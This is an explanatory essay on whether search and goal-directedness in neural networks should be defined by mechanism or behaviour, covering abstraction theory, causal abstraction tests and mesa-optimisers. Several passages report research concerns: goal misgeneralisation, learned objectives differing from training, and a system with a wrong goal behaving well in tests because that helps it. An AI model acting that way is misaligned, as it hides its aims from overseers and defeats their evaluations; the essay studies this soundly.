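# Defining search and goal-directedness in neural networks, by mechanism or by behaviour

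## Behaviour, mechanism and the question

A neural network is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is set by a large set of numbers, its weights. No programmer writes the rule. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some measure, so people who study these systems use higher-level descriptions. They may say that a chess program searches, because it tries out moves before choosing one, or that a robot is goal-directed, because it keeps reaching the same place wherever it starts. Saying that the program searches is a claim about how it arrives at its moves. Calling the robot goal-directed might also be a claim about how it works, or only about where it ends up.

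In *Research agenda*, Erik Jenner (2023) aimed to formalise abstractions of computations, which are descriptions of an algorithm that keep part of its structure and drop the rest. He suggested that such a theory might help define concepts including search processes and goal-directedness, since both are arguably abstractions of this kind. He added in a footnote that this seemed likely for search processes, but that one could also choose "purely behavioral definitions" of goal-directedness. Jenner had worked on the agenda for about two months, and he advised anyone who mainly wanted to define these concepts to tackle them directly, so the distinction is a hunch. If he is right, researchers have to examine a system's internal workings to learn whether it searches, but may be able to learn whether it is goal-directed from its behaviour alone.

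A system's behaviour is what it outputs for every input it could receive. Its mechanism is the internal steps and parts that produce those outputs. The mechanism determines the behaviour, since anyone who has the exact implementation can run it and see. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. As Jenner points out, a line of pseudocode such as "sort this list" can specify the output completely and leave the sorting algorithm open. Two systems with the same behaviour therefore always get the same classification under a behavioural definition, but may get different ones under a mechanistic definition if their mechanisms differ.

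### Three mice

A mouse looking for cheese in a grid is a common example in this literature. In a simple version, the grid is four squares by four, with no interior walls and cheese in one of the corners. The mouse starts on any other square and moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. The four possible places for the cheese and fifteen starting squares for the mouse give sixty situations, and an observer tests three mice in each.

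The table mouse carries a list with sixty rows, one for each situation. It finds the matching row and makes the move written there, and if no row matches, it stays where it is. The smell mouse follows a learned reflex. It moves up or down towards the stronger smell until it is level with the cheese, then moves sideways. The planning mouse has a map. It traces the possible routes to the cheese, counts the steps in each, and sets off on the shortest. If several are equally short, it prefers one that begins with a move up or down. All three mice reach the cheese every time and make the same move in each of the sixty situations, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

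The three mice behave differently on new grids. If the cheese is on one of the twelve squares that are not corners, the table mouse stands still, while the other two walk to the cheese exactly as before. To distinguish those two, we can return the cheese to the top right corner, place the mouse two squares to its left, and wall off the square between them. The smell passes through the wall, so the smell mouse presses up against it and gets no further. The planning mouse goes down, right, right and up, and reaches the cheese. But the planning mouse does worse if someone moves the cheese after it has learned its map. It will walk to the old spot, while the smell mouse will walk to the new one.

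Strictly speaking, the three mice never had the same behaviour, because behaviour covers every possible input and the observer tried only sixty. A commenter made the same point in reply to Mark Xu's post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), which gave a maze-solver as an example of one behaviour with several possible mechanisms. The solver might use good heuristics or depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes and then backs up to try another. The commenter replied that the two solvers would behave alike only in the mazes used for training or testing, not in all mazes.

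That is right about most real systems, but the distinction remains. The table mouse could be given a longer table that covers every four-by-four grid. The table would need just under four million rows, because there are 240 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, and 16,384 patterns of open and walled squares for the other fourteen. The mouse would then make the same moves as the planning mouse with a correct map, but it would still look them up in the table. A behavioural definition of goal-directedness has to count both mice as goal-directed or neither. A definition of search should separate them, because only the planning mouse compares routes.

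### Terms for the outside and the inside

Researchers usually describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of each action *a* in each situation *s*. Each mouse's policy puts probability 1 on a single move. If a system acts partly at random, one can estimate its policy by counting how often it takes each action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it navigated grids presented as text. They ran the model ten times on each grid and took the relative frequency of each action.

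A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the system supposedly pursues. For the mice, it could assign 1 to reaching the cheese and 0 to anything else. These numbers need not exist inside the mouse. An observer can propose a utility function and test how well the mouse's moves fit it, as easily for the table mouse as for the planning mouse.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between receiving an input and producing an output. They change with each input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a simulated mouse through pictures of mazes. About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of activations, each 16 by 16, or 32,768 numbers in all. In eleven of these grids, the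 high values are at the position corresponding to the cheese in the maze, and they move when the cheese moves.

Mini and colleagues found those sheets by eye. Often the information is more scattered, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the situation from the activations. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square of the grid in the prompt held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A two-layer probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time, and a simpler linear probe only 39.1 per cent. They concluded that the model encodes a rough map in a non-linear form. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. A powerful enough probe may also compute part of its answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

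To find out what information a network uses, an observer has to change something and see what follows. The change can be to the environment, such as walling off a square, or to the network's internal state. Mini and colleagues set a single activation to a large positive value in one of the channels that track the cheese, and the simulated mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a prompt in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of action shifted only when they did this in all layers at once. Editing a single layer had no effect, even at the positions where their probes could read the map. Evidently, editing the activations from which a probe can read information is not always enough to change the model's behaviour.

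### Why new situations matter

The practical interest in these definitions comes from cases that nobody has tested. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an early example. The experimenters used rewards to train an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent still went to the upper right corner. Mini and colleagues examined a network trained with the cheese always within a five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" had earned much the same reward throughout training, so nobody could tell from the training record which of them the network would follow.

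*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that very different motivations, including a desire for reward itself and an almost arbitrary long-term aim, would each lead an AI to act in ways that training reinforces. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with the wrong internal goal might behave well in tests because doing so is useful to it. They also note that a system that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the ability.

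Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example in which complete records of past behaviour do not determine the next decision. A medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to maximise an outcome that also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Among the patients so far, A gives an average outcome of 0.4 and B gives 0.6, and the AI knows this. It must now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The AI could be acting on either of two models of the world, both of which fit everything observed so far. With blood pressure fixed, one model gives an average of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the other gives 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so nobody who has only the records can tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove that in some new environments the same kind of data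 does rule out certain decisions. This is more likely when the value imposed in the new environment was common in the old one.

One response is to examine the network's internals. Jenner hypothesised that the most tractable way to approximate a complicated system's behaviour robustly is to approximate its internal structure. He admitted that he had little support for this beyond intuition and some examples. He also conceded that a simple program guaranteed to behave in nearly the same way would be enormously useful, even if it worked completely differently. It is unclear, however, where such a guarantee would come from.

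Goal-directedness need not be a fact about mechanism. According to *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a post on how to define the term, people who talk about goal-directedness care about a range of possible behaviours, some of them dangerous, and even a purely structural definition would have to constrain behaviour to be of interest. On this view, a system's internals are evidence about what it will do, possibly the best evidence available, but the definition need not mention them. The mechanistic and behavioural camps both want to predict behaviour on inputs that no one has tried. They disagree about whether two systems that behaved identically on every possible input could still differ in how goal-directed they are.

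### An analogy from automata

Xu illustrated the distinction with finite automata. A finite automaton is an idealised machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves among a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts the string if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state.

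Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, though it is often far larger. For example, a nondeterministic automaton can recognise strings of 0s and 1s whose third symbol from the end is a 1 with four states. On any 1, it can start a branch that treats that 1 as the third symbol from the end and checks that exactly two more follow. A deterministic automaton must keep track of the last three symbols, which takes eight states. If the 1 must instead be twentieth from the end, the nondeterministic automaton needs 21 states and the deterministic one needs more than a million.

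No list of accepted strings can prove a machine nondeterministic, since some deterministic machine accepts the same list. Xu therefore uses "nondeterministic" in two senses. A machine is nondeterministic by behaviour to the extent that its input-output mapping is simpler to describe as that of a nondeterministic automaton. It is nondeterministic by mechanism if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is therefore nondeterministic by behaviour but deterministic by mechanism. Xu likewise gives "goal-directed" a behavioural sense and a mechanistic sense. The mechanistic sense depends on whether a goal and a process pursuing it can be found inside the agent.

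The commenter liked the analogy but doubted that a "nondeterministic mechanism" makes sense. A real machine either follows a fixed rule or draws at random, and neither amounts to accepting a string because some series of choices would have worked. One could run a separate copy of the machine for each open choice, but the emulating deterministic machine already keeps track of where all those copies are. Whether the result counts as deterministic then depends on whether one describes the copies or the tracking. The objection weakens the example more than the distinction, but it shows that how we label a mechanism depends on the level at which we describe it.

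Jenner's footnote raises three questions. The first is whether "search" is a good abstraction, with an exact definition that fits the internal steps of networks nobody designed to search. The second is whether goal-directedness is a pattern in behaviour or a structure that produces the pattern, and whether the pattern is evidence about the structure. The third is which kind of definition is easier to formalise. Behavioural definitions start with an advantage because policies and utility functions are already mathematical objects, while "the same mechanism" has no formal definition yet. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either kind will succeed. They argue that behavioural measures depend on how the observer chooses to model the agent and its goal, and that probes of a system's internals face the problem that different systems can realise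 the same goal in radically different ways. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

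## What makes a description of a computation a good one

Suppose a program rounds numbers up to a multiple of 100 by repeatedly adding 1. Given 137, it counts up to 200 and stops. We could describe a run by listing every number it passes through, by tracking only whether the current number is odd or even, or by giving the number it will end on. Each description leaves out something different, and a theory of abstraction should let us determine which of them capture how the program works.

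Jenner's *Research agenda* begins with a general definition of a computation. A computation has a set of memory states, each holding everything the program needs to continue, and a step function that takes each state to the next. An encoding map turns an input into the first memory state. Another function checks whether the computation has finished, and once it has, a decoding map turns the last state into an output. For the counter, a memory state is a positive whole number, the step adds 1, and the check looks for a multiple of 100. The encoding map turns a typed numeral into a stored number, and the decoding map does the reverse. The definition also covers other machines, such as finite automata, where a memory state is the automaton's current state together with the symbols it has yet to read.

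An abstraction map *f* assigns a simpler, abstract state to each memory state. It can merge memory states but cannot add information, because the full state determines the abstract one. On its own, this allows simplifications that have nothing to do with how the program runs, so Jenner adds a consistency condition. There must be an abstract step, step′, such that

*f*(step(*m*)) = step′(*f*(*m*))

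for every memory state *m* from which the computation takes another step. On the left, the program takes a step and we simplify the result. On the right, we simplify first and then take a step within the simpler description. If the two sides always agree, someone who knows only the abstract state can follow the computation without ever looking at the full one.

Parity passes this test. Let *f*(*m*) be "odd" or "even", and let step′ swap the two. From 137, the program steps to 138, which is even. If we simplify 137 first, we get "odd", which step′ changes to "even". The results match for every number because adding 1 always changes the parity.

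If a count goes up by 1 at each step, describing it only by whether it is at least 10 fails. The description is accurate at every moment, but it doesn't contain enough information to work out the next answer. The answer is "no" for both 9 and 3, but one step later the counts are 10 and 4, and the answers are "yes" and "no". A rule that used only the current answer would have to give two different results for the same input.

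### Ruling out useless descriptions

Two useless descriptions also pass this test. One is the full computation, where *f* maps every state to itself, so the description simplifies nothing. In the other, *f* maps every state to the same abstract state, which the abstract step leaves unchanged, so the description predicts nothing.

Jenner proposes two further requirements to exclude them. The abstraction should be minimal under some measure of size or complexity, and it should be useful for predicting the aspects of the output we care about. *Public Static*, a post on what abstraction is, gives a similar construction that starts from a detailed model and a set of queries, then builds the high-level model by keeping exactly the information relevant to the queries. Both proposals make the quality of a description depend on what someone wants to know. Jenner concedes that his two requirements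 are vague and that this vagueness hides much of the difficulty.

The failed threshold shows how they work together. Suppose we want the smallest consistent description that includes whether the count is at least 10. To know whether the count will be at least 10 after the next step, we need to know whether it is at least 9 now, and to predict that, we need to know whether it is at least 8. After eight rounds, we have separated the numbers from 1 to 9 and left everything from 10 upwards in one group. This description has ten abstract states and passes the test. No smaller description would work, because any two different numbers below 10 reach 10 at different times.

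*Research agenda* left open whether there is always a unique minimal abstraction of this kind, where one abstraction is smaller than another if we can compute it from the other. Jenner later found that there is. For a finite computation, we can find it as we did with the counter. We start with the information we want and keep adding whatever we need to predict everything we've included one step ahead, until there is nothing left to add.

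Jenner did not think this was important progress, because the result is trivial when we only want information about the output. In that case the abstraction map *f* can take any memory state, run the rest of the computation, and return the answer. For the counter, *f* would turn 137, 138 and every number up to 200 into "200", and the abstract step would change nothing. This description is consistent and as small as possible, but *f* does all the rounding. Likewise, we could map every internal state of the planning mouse to the move it will eventually make. The same description would fit the mouse with the complete table, although only the planning mouse compares routes. He concluded that *f* itself has to be simple, meaning short to describe or easy to compute.

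### Leaks, small steps and encodings

Jenner acknowledged three gaps in the framework. The first is that useful abstractions are rarely exact. To allow for errors, he expected to need a probability distribution over inputs or memory states, and an abstract step that returns probabilities instead of a single next state.

The threshold question shows why both are needed. Starting from 1, the counter takes 99 steps to reach 100. The crude rule "the answer stays the same" is wrong only on the step from 9 to 10, but it is always wrong for someone who looks at the counter only when it reads 9. We could instead make the abstract step random. Only one of the nine numbers below 10 reaches 10 on the next step, so "no" becomes "yes" with probability 1/9. That is right on average for a single step, but the errors build up. After nine steps, any count that started below 10 has certainly reached it, while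 the random rule gives a probability of only about 65 per cent.

The second gap is that the consistency condition pairs each step of the computation with one abstract step, but a single step in a useful description often covers many smaller ones. If the counter stored its number as decimal digits and changed one digit at a time, it would go from 199 to 200 through 190 and 100, and "it adds 1" would be true only once the carrying had finished. A commenter on the post suggested letting the full computation take as many steps as it needs to match the next abstract state. Jenner thought this might be reasonable, but pointed out that *f* would still have to assign something to the states in between. He preferred to let the abstraction specify which moments count as high-level steps.

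The framework also leaves out how a computation is written down (its encoding). Jenner thought it suited the problem that networks are too large to understand, but not the problem that people find weights an unintuitive format. He expected moderate extensions to deal with approximation and time, but was much less sure about encoding, which he thought might be better handled outside the framework.

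Another commenter objected to treating approximation as an extension. He argued that abstractions are almost always leaky, so the complications that leaks cause should be central to the subject. He gave a safety result that holds only for exact abstractions a 20 per cent chance of being useful, and thought it would probably be missing 90 per cent of the work. Jenner agreed that practically every abstraction used to analyse a network would leak, but replied that many difficulties, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case and are worth studying there if the lessons carry over. He admitted that leaks might turn out to be the main problem if errors accumulate in ways that are hard to control, and said he had begun to work on it. His defence is reasonable as a research strategy, but it does not help much with deciding whether a particular leaky description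 of a real network is good enough, which is the usual problem in practice.

### Testing a description by intervening

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies a closely related theory to neural networks. It treats both the network and the proposed description of it as causal models, in which a rule sets each variable's value from the values of others. The network's variables are its activations. The description has far fewer variables, such as whether the first two inputs match.

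To compare the two models, a researcher sorts the network's activations into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and ignores any activations left over. A map translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. An intervention fixes some variables and lets the rest of the model run. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the description. This is the consistency condition with interventions in place of steps, a parallel *Research agenda* also draws.

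In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the input is four items, and the correct answer is "true" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two results. Given A, A, B, C, it finds a match and a mismatch and answers "false". Suppose we then run the network on D, E, F, F, where the first pair does not match, and copy the activations that supposedly hold the first pair's result into the run on A, A, B, C. If the network uses those activations as the algorithm describes, it now has two mismatches and should answer "true". Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer predicted by the algorithm.

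This is a stronger test than a probe, but it depends on finding the right place to intervene, and a network doesn't have to store each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example that computes whether two inputs are both 1. It treats the inputs as a point in a plane and rotates that point by 20 degrees, so each of the two numbers it stores is a mixture of both inputs. Overwriting one of those numbers would change both inputs. If we first undo the rotation, each input has its own axis and we can change it separately. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation by training it to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

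Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an interpretation of a network by replacing activations with ones from randomly chosen other inputs that should make no difference if the interpretation is right. If the network then performs worse, the interpretation has left out something that mattered. Geiger and colleagues express this method, too, in terms of causal abstraction. Jenner suspected that it would also fit his framework, but had not worked out how.

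Large networks rarely pass such tests perfectly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers who study the internals of these networks aim in practice for approximate causal abstraction. They can at least intervene exactly on a network's parts. Geiger and colleagues observe that nobody can measure and manipulate the parts of an economy or a brain as precisely.

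### Many explanations of one network

Passing the test would mean more if only one description could pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was so, using networks small enough to search the candidate explanations by brute force. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They counted 56 ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, using formulas up to three operations deep. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

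They searched for explanations in two directions. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way of labelling its neurons with logical operations that was consistent with the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Then they worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions worked every time. They found 159 such places, with perfect matches for both algorithms.

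Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true counts are higher, because the search skipped the denser circuits and any interpretation that spread one logical operation over several neurons.

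The simplicity of the task may partly explain why there were so many explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an interpretation has few chances to go wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, although it showed no clear further drop beyond four operations. They also examined a larger network that told handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The earlier layers were too large to search, but if they contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. These results don't establish how many explanations a large language model has, but anyone who expects the problem to go away with size has to explain why.

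Jenner's uniqueness result does not conflict with these findings. He showed that there is one smallest consistent description once we fix what it must predict. If it must predict only the output, the smallest description contains no intermediate operations. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which intermediate operations the network performs, and the output alone does not determine them.

Whether it matters that a network has several incompatible explanations depends on what the explanations are for. Méloux and colleagues recall a dispute over distributed alignment search, in which critics showed that a swap of activations can succeed by activating a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. Defenders of the method replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Incompatible explanations may be equally good for those purposes, but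 they are a problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm a network runs, including whether it searches.

Simplicity never singled out one explanation in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different account of a network because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues think it would help to apply causal abstraction more strictly, by accounting for every state of the network and giving a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Physicists, for example, can describe the same mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

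### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops it and considers any reversible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates. A researcher applies the map, swaps some of the coordinates for those from another input, and then reverses the map to get activations that the network can use. The paper proves that, if such maps are allowed and five assumptions hold, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for interventions that use values produced by actual inputs.

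One assumption is that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can. A second is that no layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations. A third is that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activations. The network must also be large enough to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one extra neuron in each layer, and it must solve the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are mostly realistic, but note that the second and third fail in some settings.

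The proof works because the map can act as a very large lookup table. Every layer retains all the information in the input, so the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable, put it in one coordinate, and keep everything else in the others. When a researcher replaces the value in that coordinate, the inverse map can produce activations that make the network give the same answer as the algorithm. This is the same trick as finishing the counter's rounding inside the abstraction map, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

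The theorem also undermines the distinction between mechanism and behaviour. If two networks behave identically and meet the theorem's other assumptions, then with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that matches one also matches the other. The statement "this network implements algorithm A", which sounds like a claim about mechanism, would therefore be true of both networks or of neither, as with a behavioural definition.

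A proof that such maps exist does not show that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They began with a small network that solved the hierarchical equality task with over 99 per cent accuracy. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer for two of the algorithms they tested, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results were easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, accuracy for both was close to perfect in every layer. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still got over 80 per cent. A third algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the map was too small to use it.

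Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models were given sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and had to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The match was perfect for models with random weights and somewhat worse for the two smallest models after full training. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training.

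An untrained model cannot have learned to identify who receives a mango, so the map must account for most of these matches. One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as it should if the test measures what the model has learned. But a linear test might miss mechanisms that use information stored non-linearly. Other researchers have found such information in networks, and Arghal and colleagues' map of the grid seems to be another example, since a two-layer probe could read it much better than a linear one. Linear maps also seem able to learn part of the task themselves, since their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own.

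Sutter and colleagues therefore argue that restricting the maps risks missing real structure, while lifting the restriction makes the test uninformative. They know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They advise researchers to decide case by case, and to use linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Jenner's requirement that the abstraction map be simple raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how simple it must be.

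A more practical check is to test the maps on unfamiliar inputs. The trained maps had worked on new sentences, but these used names from the maps' training data. In an additional experiment, Sutter and colleagues used completely different names for training and testing, and interchange intervention accuracy was low. The maps had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a variable that the model uses for any name. This kind of test can expose a map that has memorised the answers, but it can't single out one correct description.

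## What a search process is and whether it abstracts well

To check whether a network searches, we need a description of search that we can compare with what happens inside the network. We can base one on the planning mouse, since most people would call its comparison of routes a search. People disagree about whether thermostats, gradient descent and chess players who see the right move at once are searching, because those cases share only part of the mouse's procedure.

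### Definitions of search and optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for ones that score well on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The definition is mechanistic. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no algorithm. The person who designed it did the searching. The definition also excludes any model that learns the right output for each input separately, including the table mouse, whatever the size of its table.

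Most networks that classify images resemble the bottle cap. The search happens during training, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimiser because it searches the space of possible weights. If it produces a network that also searches, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the training objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger said he cares about search in particular because when a model looks through a large space of options and selects by some criterion, that criterion becomes an objective of sorts.

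The definition doesn't specify what counts as "search" or "explicitly represented". Hubinger and colleagues admit that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", and that this makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that they have picked out only one kind of optimisation, which Demski calls selection. A selection process can produce any option in its search space, find out how good it is, and try again, because only the final output matters. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by its sensors as it flies and can't try several routes and keep the best. Thermostats and plants are controllers too. A chess program does both, since it can't take back a move but chooses each one by considering many. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best way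 we know to make a powerful controller.

He tried three ways to make the distinction exact and found a counterexample to each. The first was that selection requires perfect feedback, but a chess program has only rough estimates of how good a move is. The second was that in selection, trying one option leaves the value of the others unchanged. That is also true for a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds, but the gambler faces a control problem because every pull costs money. The third was that in selection only the end result matters, but natural selection, which he was sure counts as selection, runs continuously.

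Demski finally considered that "selection" and "control" might describe two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. If so, whether a system searches would depend partly on who is analysing it. But selection, as he describes it, depends on a system's internals, since the system must actually produce options and evaluate them. Control, as he describes it, depends on how well the system does, whatever happens inside it.

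John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who works on abstraction, defines general-purpose search more broadly, as a process that takes a problem or goal from a wide range and returns a plan that solves it. He objects to the common picture of search as producing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops might first find a free hour, then choose the shop closest to where they will be, and leave the exact route until later. As stated, this definition is behavioural. A table with a plan for every goal would satisfy it, and is ruled out only because it would be impractically large.

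Biologists use "search" in yet another sense. In *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues list its essential components as a functional goal, uncertainty about the goal's location, adaptive changes of position and, often, a stopping rule. An animal looking for food can meet these conditions while following a single path, which would make it a controller in Demski's terms.

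For networks, the useful common core of search has four parts: a generator that produces candidates, an evaluator that checks or scores them, a selection rule that determines which to keep, and a stopping rule that ends the process. The planning mouse traces routes, counts their steps, keeps the shortest, and stops when there are no routes left.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes systems by when they do the work. A direct optimiser works out a solution to each new problem when it meets it. If *U*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, it computes

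*a*\*(*s*) = argmax over *a* of *U*(*s*, *a*),

which means the action with the highest value. It has to do this again for every new situation.

An amortised optimiser learns from a collection of situations *s*ᵢ and good answers *a*ᵢ. Training chooses the parameters φ of a function *g* to make its answers as close as possible to the good ones:

φ\* = argmin over φ of Σᵢ loss(*g*(*s*ᵢ; φ), *a*ᵢ).

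After that, the system just computes *g*(*s*; φ\*) for each new situation. This is called an amortised policy because it spreads a large initial computation over many uses. The smell mouse's reflex is an example. If a search takes 1,000 operations per decision, and a learned rule takes 10 but needs a million operations to train, the rule uses fewer operations in total after a little over a thousand decisions.

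The two methods also respond differently to more computation. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, while an amortised one makes the best guess it can from its data. If the data contain no good solutions, more computation won't help. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough time, whereas Millidge estimates that an amortised player would need to see millions of games. He expects amortised systems to stay closer to their past behaviour, while a direct optimiser with enough computation could move arbitrarily far from its own.

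Many successful systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible moves but uses learned rules to suggest promising ones and estimate how good a position is without playing it out. Millidge cites cognitive science research suggesting that people switch between them, acting mostly on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they can concentrate.

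In these terms, a mesa-optimiser is a direct optimiser that appears inside a network trained to be an amortised optimiser. This could happen when solving a problem directly is the best way to predict its solution.

### Breadth-first search on five nodes

A small example shows what it takes to describe a search as an abstraction. In a graph of five nodes, two-way links connect A to B and C, B to D, and C to E. A program starts at A and looks for E, keeping a list of nodes it has found but not yet examined. In breadth-first search, it takes the node that has been on the list longest and checks whether it is E. If not, it adds any neighbours it hasn't seen before to the end of the list.

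The program's memory contains far more than this account mentions. It has five slots for node names, a pointer to the next slot to read, and another to the next empty slot. Each node has a flag that records whether the program has seen it. Other entries record the node being examined, the place in its list of neighbours, and the next instruction. The links and the goal are also in memory, but they never change.

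Our abstraction map *f* keeps the ordered list of names between the two pointers, which represents the nodes waiting, and the set of flagged nodes, which represents the nodes seen. It drops everything else, including old names still in slots the program has already read.

In the first round, the program copies "A" from its slot, moves the reading pointer, and compares A with E. It looks up the first neighbour, B, checks its flag, writes "B" in the next empty slot, moves the other pointer, and sets the flag. It does the same five things for C, then looks for another neighbour and finds none. That makes fourteen machine steps and one abstract step. Counted the same way, the whole search takes 45 machine steps and five abstract ones.

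| Node taken | Machine steps | Nodes waiting afterwards | Nodes seen afterwards |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Start | – | A | A |
| A | 14 | B, C | A, B, C |
| B | 11 | C, D | A, B, C, D |
| C | 11 | D, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| D | 6 | E | A, B, C, D, E |
| E | 3 | None; goal found | A, B, C, D, E |

The consistency condition fails if we apply *f* after every machine step. Partway through the first round, the program has added B but has not yet looked up C. The abstract state is then "waiting: B; seen: A and B", so the abstract step would examine B, while the program goes on to add C. If we apply *f* only at the start of each round, the abstract steps and the program always agree. Jenner wanted an abstraction to specify this kind of choice.

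This map also passes the test that the map to the final answer failed. It copies a few names and flags and leaves the searching to the program. The abstract step is the same for every graph, so we don't need a new description for a graph with a hundred more nodes.

### One description for two kinds of search

Depth-first search takes the newest node on the list instead of the oldest. After examining A, it takes C and then E, so it finishes in three rounds. The two programs have something in common, and a good definition of search should cover both.

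To describe them together, we have to drop the order of the waiting nodes. After the first round, both programs are then in the state "waiting: B and C; seen: A, B and C". Breadth-first search takes B next, which leaves C and D waiting. Depth-first search takes C, which leaves B and E. No function can return both results, so the abstract step must allow several successors. If we write *x* → *y* when the description permits *y* to follow *x*, the condition becomes:

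if a program goes from *m* to *m*′ in one round, then *f*(*m*) → *f*(*m*′).

Computer scientists call this simulation. Every round of the program must match a permitted abstract step, but the program need not be able to take every permitted step. A stricter relation, bisimulation, requires a match in both directions. Neither program would meet it, because each always makes the same choice between B and C. *Research agenda* mentions both relations, and Jenner thought simulation was a good candidate for abstractions. A commenter also proposed allowing several successors, so that one description could cover a circuit whose parts can run in different orders.

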